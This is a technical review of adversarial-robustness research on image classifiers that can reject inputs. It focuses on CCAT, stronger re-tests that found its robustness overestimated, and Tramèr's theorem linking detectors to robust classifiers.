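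The choice of 99% TPR matters less. At 95% TPR, the system may reject up to 5% of correctly classified clean images. Moving from 99% to 95% lowered CCAT's L2 error on CIFAR-10 only from 52.2% to 48.2%, although it halved the L0 error, from 23.0% to 11.1%. AT-50%'s error fell most against L0 attacks on SVHN, from 73.6% to 38.9%. CCAT still had lower error than AT-50% against every unseen attack. Stutz and colleagues concluded that the gains did not justify rejecting so many more clean images.

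### Successful perturbations that the attacks missed

Some of CCAT's errors in the table are too low to be right. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the L2 budget includes every perturbation in the L-infinity training budget, so the true error under L2 attacks must be at least as high as under L-infinity attacks. But the measured L2 error was lower, at 29.0% against 39.1% on SVHN and 52.2% against 68.4% on CIFAR-10.

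The L2 attacks must have missed perturbations that the L-infinity attacks had found. CCAT's true L2 error is at least about 39% on SVHN and 68% on CIFAR-10. (The denominator of the error can also change slightly between norms, so these minimums are not exact.)

The L1 result on MNIST fails the same check. Changing 15 pixels by at most 1.0 each gives an L1 norm of at most 15, so the L1 budget of 18 covers every L0 attack in the test. The L0 attacks produced an error of 14.8%, so the true L1 error is at least about 15%, although the L1 attacks produced only 1.8%.

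The AT-50% figures pass all three checks. CCAT still has a large lead over AT-50% under L2 attacks. Its corrected figures are at least 39% on SVHN and at least 68% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.4% and 98.4% for AT-50%. But a better L2 search could raise CCAT's figures further.

The paper's tests of its attacks also suggest that CCAT's errors were still rising when the search stopped. The next table shows the error on SVHN after a single run of PGD-Conf within the L-infinity budget used in training. With backtracking, the attack undoes any step that doesn't raise the confidence in a wrong class, then takes smaller steps.

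| PGD-Conf on SVHN | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps from the clean image | 38.4% | 4.0% |
| 200 steps from the clean image | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 steps from the clean image | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| 2,000 steps from the clean image | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| 2,000 steps from a random start | 51.8% | 5.2% |
| 300 steps from the clean image, no backtracking | 38.1% | 2.6% |

CCAT's measured error was only 5% at 200 attack steps. Increasing the steps from 1,000 to 2,000 added just half a percentage point, but combining all 84 runs raised the error to 39.1%. The strongest single run reached 23.6% and no other run exceeded 13.7%, so different runs broke different images. For AT-50%, the strongest single run reached 52.1% and the combination reached 56.0%.

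The attack's objective matters even more than the number of steps. Within the training budget on CIFAR-10, CCAT's error was 9.8% under PGD-CE and 63.0% under PGD-Conf. PGD-CE usually found a wrong answer but did not optimize for high confidence in it.

The black-box results also suggest that PGD-Conf underestimated CCAT's error. At the doubled L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10, CCAT's error was 72.6% under PGD-Conf and 87.4% under the black-box attacks. An attacker who can compute gradients has strictly more information than one who can't, so a thorough gradient attack should have done at least as well. Tramèr and Boneh saw a similar pattern in an adversarially trained MNIST network whose filters hid useful gradients.

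Stutz and colleagues take the need for many restarts as a sign that CCAT is harder to "crack". Attacks do need more computation as a result, but the attacker needs only one success per image, and the L2 results show that this search missed many successful attacks. CCAT's measured robustness was lower in later tests with other attacks.

### Published defences as baselines

Stutz and colleagues also ran their tests on networks that other researchers had published. On CIFAR-10 these were:

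- TRADES, trained on L-infinity attacks only;
- multi-steepest descent (MSD), trained on L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together;
- a ResNet-50 from Mądry's group, trained with standard adversarial training in L-infinity;
- two detectors, LID and Mahalanobis, which use the internal signals of an ordinary network to judge whether an input is an attack.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.03 | L-infinity, 0.06 | L2 | L1 | L0 | Frames |
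|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% (at least 68%) | 58.8% | 23.0% | 66.1% |
| AT-100% | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 72.3% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 45.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 42.3% | 73.3% |
| TRADES | 43.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% | 96.9% | 36.9% | 72.1% |
| MSD | 53.2% | 89.4% | 88.5% | 68.6% | 39.2% | 82.6% |
| LID detector | 99.0% | 99.2% | 70.6% | 89.4% | 47.0% | 66.1% |
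| Mahalanobis detector | 94.1% | 95.3% | 90.6% | 97.6% | 49.8% | 70.0% |

At both L-infinity budgets, CCAT had the largest error of the five adversarially trained networks in the table. At a budget of 0.06, its error was 92.4%, and the errors of the other four ranged from 81.0% to 90.3%.

The networks differ too much in size for the table to isolate the effect of the training method. CCAT's network has 4.3 million weights, MSD's has 11.1 million and TRADES's has 46.1 million. AT-100% and the ResNet-50 show how much the network can matter, since both used adversarial training with the same budget. The ResNet-50's error was 15 points lower at that budget and 30 points lower under L0 attacks, but no lower under L2 and L1 attacks.

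CCAT's low L1 and L0 errors are more impressive because its network is small. Its L1 error was lower than that of MSD, which was trained on L1 attacks, though only with a budget of up to 12, while the test allowed 24. CCAT's L2 lead over TRADES is much less secure, because it shrinks from 19 points to at most about 3 when CCAT's L2 error includes the perturbations found by the L-infinity attacks.

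Stutz and colleagues trained the final step of each of the two detectors separately on every kind of attack, so the L2, L1 and L0 attacks were not really unseen for them. The detectors also faced only PGD-CE and PGD-Conf, neither of which is designed to fool a detector directly. They still failed on more than 94% of the images within the L-infinity training budget.

### Noise images and corrupted photographs

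CCAT rejected every distal example on all three datasets. The attack started from a random noise image and changed each pixel value by at most 0.3 on MNIST or 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. This is a narrow search on the two colour datasets. Hein and colleagues had allowed changes ten times as large, up to 0.3, in their experiment with attacked noise on CIFAR-10.

The results on corrupted images suggest that CCAT networks reject noise in general. CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and compression. At 99% TPR, the average error was 8.5% for CCAT, 12.3% for ordinary training and 16.2% for AT-50%. These figures cover only the images each network accepted, and CCAT rejected 27.9% on average. Without a threshold, CCAT's error was 27.2%.

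Most of the rejections came from four kinds of noise:

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Rejected by CCAT | CCAT error, no threshold | AT-50% error, no threshold | Ordinary error, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 100% | 84.9% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Shot | 100% | 84.5% | 16.7% | 13.7% |
| Speckle | 100% | 83.0% | 16.7% | 13.8% |
| Impulse | 99.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% | 14.5% |

AT-50% rejected fewer than 4% of these noisy images and classified most of them correctly. CCAT rejected nearly all of them, yet each kind of noise counted as 0% error in its average. The CCAT network apparently responds to random noise as it does to the attacks it was trained on.

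Leaving out the four kinds of noise raises CCAT's average error from 8.5% to about 10.8% and lowers that of ordinary training from 12.3% to about 12.0%. The remaining difference comes from glass blur. The ordinary network accepted most of the glass-blurred images and misclassified 40.8% of them, while CCAT rejected 68.9% and misclassified 14.7% of the rest. On the other 14 kinds of corruption, ordinary training had a slightly lower average error, about 10.0% against 10.5% for CCAT. There is thus little sign that CCAT classifies corrupted images better than ordinary training does. It does better than AT-50%, but AT-50% already makes more mistakes on clean images.

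The results on MNIST-C's corrupted digits have the same problem. CCAT's error was 5.7%, compared with 12.6% for AT-50% and 32.8% for ordinary training. But CCAT rejected every motion-blurred digit, whereas AT-50% rejected none and misclassified only 2.7% of them. Here too, the ranking depends on the threshold. At 95% TPR, CCAT's error was 5.5%, higher than TRADES at 3.2% and MSD at 4.4%.

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeated the CIFAR-10-C test in a way that avoids two of these difficulties. They used the same architecture, ResNet-18, for every defence and reported results for ten kinds of corruption, none of them noise. They set the threshold at 95% TPR and averaged the results over five levels of severity.

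| Damage | CCAT accuracy | TRADES accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 83.0% | 79.9% |
| Motion blur | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Zoom blur | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| Snow | 89.4% | 78.8% |
| Frost | 88.2% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 76.3% | 63.5% |
| Brightness | 92.7% | 81.0% |
| Contrast | 56.0% | 45.2% |
| Elastic warping | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| JPEG compression | 91.9% | 84.5% |
| Mean of the ten | 84.2% | 74.4% |

CCAT was more accurate on all ten, so its advantage over adversarial training on corrupted images doesn't depend on noise or on a difference in architecture. Part of that advantage reflects CCAT's better accuracy on clean images, which was 92.4% against 86.1% for TRADES at the same threshold. Pang and colleagues did not include an ordinary network in this comparison or report how many corrupted images each defence rejected.

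## Adaptive attacks on the confidence threshold

To beat a system that can reject inputs, an attacker has to find an input that the model misclassifies with enough confidence to avoid rejection. Most standard attacks aim only for misclassification, so they make a reject option seem stronger than it is. Stutz, Hein and Schiele searched for confident mistakes when they tested CCAT, but later researchers found many they had missed by using better searches.

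### Why ordinary attacks miss confident mistakes

Standard PGD only lowers the probability of the true class. With ten classes, it may therefore end at an image where each of the nine wrong classes has a probability of about 0.11. Every CCAT threshold in the original experiments would reject such an image.

Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation stop where the label changes. At that point the two leading classes have equal probabilities, so neither can exceed 0.5. CCAT's thresholds of 0.85 on MNIST and 0.60 on SVHN reject every such image, even if the network makes a confident mistake slightly farther away. Only the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.40 could accept one.

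An experiment by Pang and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They ran AutoAttack, which tries only to change the predicted label, on a CIFAR-10 network with their own rejection method. Without rejection, the network classified 48.6% of the images correctly. With a threshold that rejected at most 5% of its correct answers, it classified 84.3% of the accepted images correctly. If the threshold rejected exactly 5% of the correct answers, it accepted about one in six of the wrong ones.

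With standard adversarial training and the same rejection method, accuracy on accepted images was only 56.2% under a multi-target attack, which tries each wrong class in turn. Part of the difference arises because AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it can't change the label, and the original image usually passes the threshold easily.

### Earlier attacks on detectors

Researchers had seen this problem before CCAT. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting attacked images, from seven recent papers. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know the detector existed. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for each detector, knowing its weights. Against these attacks, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and the other two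 helped only on simple datasets.

One of the detectors gives the network an eleventh class for attacked images. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of the attacks made on the unprotected network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the protected network, it succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even without an adaptive attack, because catching 70% of the attacks meant flagging 40% of clean images.

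Another detector is a separate network, so the attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined them into one function. It keeps the classifier's scores $Z_F(x)_i$ for the $N$ ordinary classes and adds a score for "attacked":

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j,$$

where $Z_D(x)$ is positive if the detector flags the image. Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8. If the detector outputs 0.5, the extra score is 12 and the combined function answers "attacked". If the detector outputs −0.5, the extra score is 4 and the ordinary class wins. The attacker now has a single goal, which is to make a wrong ordinary class win. This attack also succeeded every time, with an average perturbation of 2.31.

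Carlini and Wagner warn that the choice of loss function is critical, because the most obvious one often makes a detector look far more robust than it is. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski et al., 2021) reports a related difficulty, which is that attacks with two goals often over-optimize one at the expense of the other. The paper's attack adjusts the direction of each step so that progress on one goal doesn't undo progress on the other, and it evaded four recent detectors.

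A confidence threshold is simpler to attack, because raising the probability of a wrong class helps both to change the network's answer and to pass the threshold. Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot (2019) ran a separate search for each wrong class and kept the result with the highest confidence. If every search found its true maximum, no attack could do better against a threshold above 0.5, since a class with more than half the probability is always the network's answer. Stutz and colleagues knew of this method but chose a single search that, at each step, raises the probability of whichever wrong class is then the most probable.

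### The original search

The PGD-Conf attack starts once from the clean image and ten times from random perturbations of it. It adds momentum to PGD by averaging each step's direction with those of earlier steps, giving the earlier ones a weight of 0.9, which smooths out sudden changes of direction. It begins with a step size of 0.001 and divides it by 1.1 whenever it backtracks from a failed move.

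Backtracking helped in the original tests, but it has two drawbacks. First, the search can't pass through a dip in confidence to reach a higher peak beyond it. Second, the step size never increases after it shrinks. After 48 failed moves it is about a hundredth of its starting value, and crossing a budget of 0.03 would then take about 3,000 steps, three times as many as the whole attack has.

The SVHN results suggest that the search often got stuck. A search that reliably finds the worst case succeeds on nearly the same images every time, so combining many runs adds little. The best single run found 93% of the error that all 84 runs found together for adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images, but only 60% for CCAT.

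The 84 runs were also less thorough than a reader might assume from their number. According to the list of attacks in the CCAT paper, 50 were standard PGD runs, which only lower the probability of the true class, only 11 were PGD-Conf runs, and the other 22 or so were black-box attacks.

Suppose each attack run has a 1% chance of finding a confident mistake on some image. Then 84 runs find one 57% of the time, and 11 runs only about 10%. If many images are like this, the combined error will keep rising as runs are added.

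### A search for each wrong class

Chen and colleagues (2023) trained CCAT networks with the original settings and attacked them with a method much closer to the 2019 one. For each wrong class, they searched for the perturbation that maximised the logarithm of that class's probability. Each search took 200 steps with momentum, starting from the clean image and from five random points.

They repeated every search with three step sizes: 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1 on MNIST. An image counted as broken if any search found a wrong answer that passed the threshold. For comparison, they ran PGD with backtracking, using 1,000 steps and 10 random restarts.

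The table gives the robust accuracy with detection, the share of images that the system classifies correctly when clean and either rejects or classifies correctly under attack. The first budget for each dataset was used in training. The last two columns add AutoAttack to the search, and the final one is for standard adversarial training with its own confidence threshold.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | CCAT, backtracking search | CCAT, search per class | CCAT, AutoAttack added | Adversarial training, same attacks |
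|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 0% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% | 5.5% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

The largest change was on SVHN at the doubled budget. CCAT classified about 91% of clean SVHN images correctly with confidence above the threshold. The backtracking search succeeded on about a third of these images, and the per-class search succeeded on nine tenths.

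In the backtracking results on SVHN, doubling the budget lowered the measured accuracy by only 1.8 points, although the attacker could move every value twice as far. Such a small drop already suggested that the search wasn't using the larger budget. With a separate search for each class, doubling the budget lowered the accuracy by 36 points.

The new result at the doubled budget is less surprising on CIFAR-10, because the original attacks, when combined, had already produced an error above 90% there.

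The new attacks also change how CCAT compares with adversarial training. In the original SVHN results at the doubled budget, CCAT's error was 35 points lower than adversarial training's on a mix of half clean and half attacked images. In the re-test, CCAT was 6 points less accurate than adversarial training on attacked images alone. The differences between the two methods on SVHN at the training budget and on CIFAR-10 at the doubled budget were within the sampling error for 1,000 images. CCAT was clearly better only on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, where adversarial training failed on every image.

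On SVHN and CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues let each system reject 5% of correctly classified clean images, where Stutz and colleagues had allowed 1%. The looser limit raises the confidence threshold and makes an attack harder, so it can't explain why the new attack broke so many more images. However, Chen and colleagues trained each network only once, so another training run could give somewhat different figures.

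The comparison doesn't show which change to the search mattered most. Chen and colleagues used 32,400 steps per image (nine wrong classes × three step sizes × six starting points × 200 steps), about three times as many as the backtracking search used. They also changed the objective and the way the search moves, and didn't test these changes one at a time.

### Why flat regions hinder the search

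CCAT's training makes confident mistakes hard to find with gradients. The gradient of the probability $p_k$ of class $k$ is

$$\nabla p_k = p_k\Big(\nabla g_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla g_j\Big),$$

where $g_j$ is the network's raw score for class $j$. If the scores barely change as the image changes, all the gradients on the right are close to zero, and so is the gradient of $p_k$.

CCAT trains the network towards this kind of flat output in the outer half of the budget. PGD still takes full-size steps there because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But those signs depend on tiny, accidental slopes and may be of little help in finding a confident mistake.

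Suppose the probability of a wrong class stays near 0.1 for perturbations between 0.005 and 0.025, apart from small ripples, and then rises to 0.9 at 0.03. A search that takes steps of 0.001 and accepts only improvements can get stuck on the first ripple. A search that takes steps of 0.01 and accepts every move can cross the flat region in two or three steps, if its momentum keeps it moving in the same direction. Trying several step sizes therefore makes an attack more likely to cross the region.

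The starting point matters for the same reason. The network's output is still changing quickly close to the clean image, so the first gradients are useful, whereas a random start may land in the flat region. This fits the original SVHN results, where PGD-Conf found far more mistakes from the clean image than from a random start.

A near-uniform output also makes it hard to choose a target. Suppose one wrong class has a probability of 0.11 and another has 0.10. PGD-Conf increases the probability of the first, which might peak at 0.35 and be rejected at a threshold of 0.60. The second might reach 0.90 in another direction, but PGD-Conf won't search in that direction unless the second class happens to overtake the first. Running a separate search for each wrong class covers both directions.

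The logarithm probably contributed less. For a single class, the gradient of $\log p_k$ is the gradient of $p_k$ divided by $p_k$, so both point the same way. If the attack uses only the signs of the gradient's components, the logarithm matters only when $p_k$ is so small that the computer rounds the gradient of $p_k$ to zero.

CCAT's training may encourage this problem. It uses a 40-step search with backtracking, and its loss counts only the mistakes that this search finds. The network can lower the loss by removing confident mistakes, or by surrounding them with flat regions that the search can't cross. PGD-Conf uses the same objective and backtracking, so it probably misses many of the same mistakes. The network would then look more robust than it is, which researchers call gradient masking.

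### Multi-target attacks on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues ran a second set of stronger tests, attacking CCAT and TRADES on CIFAR-10 within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Both defenses used a ResNet-18 and a confidence threshold at 95% TPR. The table gives the accuracy on accepted images. They ran two versions of GAMA, another gradient attack.

| Attack | CCAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 51.7% | 57.6% |
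| GAMA, PGD version | 49.8% | 56.9% |
| GAMA, Frank–Wolfe version | 38.0% | 50.9% |
| Multi-target | 34.2% | 53.7% |

When the multi-target attack replaced PGD, CCAT lost 17.5 points and TRADES lost only 3.9. The multi-target attack used 18,000 steps per image (100 steps from each of 20 starting points for each of the nine wrong classes), compared with 1,000 for PGD with its ten restarts. But TRADES lost little under the same increase in steps, so PGD had missed many more mistakes on the CCAT network than on the TRADES network.

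All four attacks optimize only for misclassification and do not account for the confidence threshold. An attack that also optimized for high confidence could lower CCAT's figure further. The 27.7% that Chen and colleagues measured at the same budget is consistent with this, although their measure also counts rejected clean images as failures.

At a budget of 16/255, Pang and colleagues report results for CCAT and TRADES only under ordinary PGD. CCAT's accuracy on accepted images was 45.1%, compared with 37.6% for TRADES, so CCAT seemed to handle the larger budget better. Under the stronger attacks from Chen and colleagues, CCAT's robust accuracy with detection was only 8.8%, compared with 15.1% for TRADES with a confidence threshold.

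### What the re-tests imply for other norms

In both papers, the stronger attacks on CCAT used only L-infinity budgets. Pang and colleagues also ran an L2 test, but with ordinary PGD and a budget of about 0.5, a quarter of the budget Stutz and colleagues used. CCAT's accuracy on accepted images there was 67.1%, slightly below TRADES at 67.9% and standard adversarial training at 69.1%.

The L-infinity results nevertheless limit CCAT's L2 robustness, because every perturbation that Chen and colleagues tried at 8/255 is also within the original L2 budget of 2. Under L2 attacks of size 2, their CCAT networks' robust accuracy with detection can't exceed 45.3% on SVHN or 27.7% on CIFAR-10.

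CCAT could still be well ahead of adversarial training under L2 attacks. The L-infinity results on MNIST don't rule this out, because shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 size of 8.4, far outside the L2 budget of 3. A separate L2 search for each wrong class would show how much of CCAT's original lead is real.

These results also set no upper limit on CCAT's robustness to L1 attacks, L0 attacks or repainted borders. An attacker with an L1 budget of 24 can shift every value by at most about 2/255, and Chen and colleagues tested no budget that small. An L0 attacker can change only ten values, and a border attack does not change the middle of the image.

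CCAT's low SVHN errors under L2, L1 and L0 attacks therefore still depend on the original searches. The L2 figure is known to be too low, and the L1 and L0 figures may be too. Stutz and colleagues write that the step size was much harder to tune for L1 and L0 attacks, and that PGD in the L0 norm seemed to get stuck easily at poor solutions. Their L0 tests also included black-box attacks that don't follow gradients, so the L0 figure depends less on PGD, but it remains in doubt.

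## Theorems on how much a reject option can add

A better search for attacks can always lower the measured robustness of a system that rejects inputs, so tests alone leave its true robustness uncertain. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that one can turn a detector robust to changes of a given size into an ordinary classifier robust to changes half as large. Any claim about a detector's robustness therefore implies a claim about a classifier's, which is easier to check because researchers have a much better idea of how robust classifiers can be.

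### Robust accuracy with detection

A detector here means a classifier with one extra answer, "reject", written $\bot$. It succeeds on an image $x$ of class $y$ if it meets two conditions:

- it gives the unaltered image the label $y$;
- it answers $y$ or $\bot$ on every altered version within distance $\epsilon$.

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which it succeeds:

$$A_{\text{det}}(\epsilon) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x)=y \ \text{ and } \ f(\hat{x}) \in \{y,\bot\} \text{ for all } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon\big].$$

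The distance $d$ can be any metric, so the distance between two images is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. A detector that rejects everything scores 0%, because it fails the first condition on every image.

This measure is slightly stricter than the error that Stutz and colleagues used. In the earlier example of 100 test images, the network's error was 37.5%, which leaves 62.5%. Its robust accuracy with detection is only 60%, because it classifies 90 clean images correctly with enough confidence and the attack breaks 30 of them.

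### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector succeeds on the panda photograph up to distance 1, and an attacker has moved the photograph by at most 0.5. Tramèr's classifier works as follows.

1. Run the detector on the altered photograph. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search the images within 0.5 of the altered photograph for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
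3. If the search finds none, return a random label.

The detector never accepts a wrong label within distance 1 of the original photograph. The altered photograph is within that distance, so a label from step 1 must be "panda". The search in step 2 always finds an accepted image, because the detector accepts the original, which is at most 0.5 from the altered photograph. If the search finds a different accepted image first, that image is also at most 0.5 from the altered photograph and so at most 1 from the original, which means its label is "panda" too.

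The same argument works for every image on which the detector succeeds, so the classifier's robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ is at least $A_{\text{det}}(\epsilon)$. Its accuracy on clean images is at least as high as the detector's, because it copies every label the detector gives.

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. Two flipped bits can't turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. To correct errors, the receiver picks the nearest codeword, which works only if at most one bit was flipped. Clean images correspond to the codewords, and the attacker's change to the flipped bits.

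### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction starts with a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. The detector computes the classifier's label for an input, then searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of that input and rejects the input if any of them gets a different label.

Suppose the classifier answers "panda" on every image within 0.5 of the photograph. The detector then accepts the clean photograph. If an attacker could move it by 1 and have the detector accept "gibbon", every image within 0.5 of the altered photograph would also be a "gibbon". That includes the midpoint between the two photographs, which is within 0.5 of the original and so has the label "panda". This is a contradiction, so no such attack exists. (Midpoints always exist in the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. In L0, which counts whole values, the argument works for even budgets.)

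Doubling the distance can make a large difference. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 47.6% at 8/255 and 10.8% at 16/255. If the first figure is right, the slow detector built from this network would have a robust accuracy with detection of 47.6% at 16/255. With confidence thresholds, adversarial training reached only 10.5% at that budget and CCAT 8.8%, far short of what rejection allows in principle.

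However, the slow detector would reject many clean images. It accepts a clean image only if no image within 8/255 gets a different label, so it would answer correctly on 47.6% of clean images, compared with 84.8% for the network alone. CCAT's 99% TPR rule does not allow such losses. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that in two-class problems, any abstention rule that improves robustness also worsens performance on unattacked inputs.

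### How much the slow search matters

Nobody can run these searches exactly on a neural network. Within 4/255 of a typical CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 values can take nine levels, so there are about $10^{2931}$ images to check. Gradient methods could approximate the search, but on a CCAT network the flat regions that hinder attackers would hinder these methods too.

Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no additional training data. It uses the trained detector unchanged and adds computation only when an input arrives. If an extraordinary claim about a detector's robustness were true, extra computation alone would therefore turn that detector into an extraordinarily robust classifier. There is some evidence that computation isn't what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images,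 but not on new images. For one artificial problem, Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robustness requires more data, however much computation is available.

Tramèr acknowledges that the argument is not conclusive. Other researchers have constructed problems where a robust classifier exists but no efficient method can find it. Tramèr replies that these problems are unnatural, and that human vision shows ordinary images can be recognized robustly and efficiently.

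In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) later constructed a task on which a defender who computes after seeing the input can resist attackers that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. Each correct answer must extend a long chain of computation. A fixed model eventually runs out of the steps computed during training, while the defender can compute more. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and on a task where an input has many valid answers. Gluch and colleagues leave the corresponding question for classification open, and note that Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply to their setting. They also cite a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues in which none of the tested defences that compute at test time improved on fixed models. So extra computation at test time can help in theory, but there is little evidence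 that it greatly improves image classifiers.

### The claims of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he calculated a lower bound on robust accuracy with detection by subtracting three quantities from 100%: the share of clean images rejected, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's error on clean images. He then compared this bound with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the budget. The table gives seven of the comparisons.

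| Dataset and year of the detector | Attack budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2021 | L2, 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 2018 (Mahalanobis) | L-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, 2017 | L-infinity, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
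| ImageNet, 2019 | L-infinity, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet, 2019 | L-infinity, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier better than any known. Tramèr describes these classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That is true of most of them, but three would beat the best known classifier by less than 10 points. None of the detector papers claimed a breakthrough in classification.

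The MNIST claim in the first row can't be right. An L2 budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8. In Stutz and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis detector failed on more than 94% of images at less than half the budget in the table. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

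Results for certified defences, which prove robustness for individual images, agree closely with the theorem. The best certified classifier in the survey had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. The reverse construction is also fast in this case, because the detector can check the certificate instead of searching. Applied to the 39% classifier, it would give a detector with 39% robust accuracy at 8/255, but only 39% accuracy on clean images. The agreement is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because unlimited computation clearly helps certification, since checking every nearby image would certify any classifier that is in fact robust.

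### The test applied to CCAT

Stutz and colleagues reported an error of 52.2% for CCAT on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2, which is a robust accuracy of 47.8%. Their error excludes images that have no accepted version, and it can count an image as a success even if the network rejects the clean version. CCAT accepted about 95% of clean images, so correcting for both lowers the robust accuracy by at most about 3 points. If their claim holds, Tramèr's theorem implies that a slow classifier exists with a robust accuracy of 45% to 48% at an L2 radius of 1.

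The best classifier in Tramèr's survey scored 66% at radius 0.85 and 36% at 1.35. Linear interpolation gives about 57% at radius 1, well above the score CCAT's result implies, so the claim was not implausible.

It was still wrong, because the L-infinity attacks in the same paper imply a true error of at least about 68%. The test can expose a claim that is too good to be true, but it misses inflated claims that stay below what the best classifiers achieve.

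CCAT's L2 result on MNIST looks more suspicious. An error of 0.3% at a budget of 3 implies a classifier with roughly 99% accuracy at radius 1.5. The best MNIST classifier in the survey scored 72% at radius 2.1. To match the implied figure, that classifier's accuracy would have to fall from roughly 99% at radius 1.5 to 72% at radius 2.1. Neither of the later re-tests of CCAT covered L2 attacks on MNIST.

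### Recent detectors with guarantees

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, looked for a construction fast enough to deploy. They use the margin $q(x)$, the gap between the highest class score and the next. If the network's scores can change by at most $L$ times the L2 distance moved, an attack of size at most $\epsilon$ that changes the label satisfies

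$$q(\hat{x}) \le cL\epsilon - q(x), \qquad c = \sqrt{2}.$$

An attacked image therefore has a small margin if the original had a large one, and Tramèr's factor of two follows directly. Suppose the detector accepts only images with a margin above $cL\epsilon/2$. Any attack on an accepted clean image then produces an image with a margin below $cL\epsilon/2$, which the detector rejects. The accepted clean images are also exactly those for which the standard certificate guarantees a fixed label within a radius, $q(x)/(cL)$, greater than $\epsilon/2$.

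For ordinary networks, the known values of $L$ are too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate $L$ near each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack tested, but only 62% to 82% of those rejections came with a proof. The condition for a proof also involves the original image, so a defender who sees only the attacked image can't check the condition.

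At an L2 radius of 0.5, one of the detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images on an ordinary network, so its robust accuracy with detection was at most 6.4%. Adversarial training cut that rejection rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks, so robust accuracy with detection was at most 67.8%. Under the reduction, this implies nothing remarkable about classification at radius 0.25, because an L2-trained network in Scionis and colleagues' tests already classified 77.1% of images correctly at radius 0.5 without rejecting any.

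Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. Their detector compares an image's neighbours in a network's feature space with its neighbours after a secret rounding of pixel values to prime numbers. It distinguished clean CIFAR-10 images from AutoAttack images with 97.9% accuracy, at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. If half of the test images were clean, the false-alarm and missed-attack rates add up to 4.2%. With a typical clean error of 5%, the robust accuracy with detection would be about 91%. At half these budgets, the best classifiers in Tramèr's survey reached robust accuracies of 85% and 79% respectively, so the claim would imply a breakthrough if it held for every possible attack.

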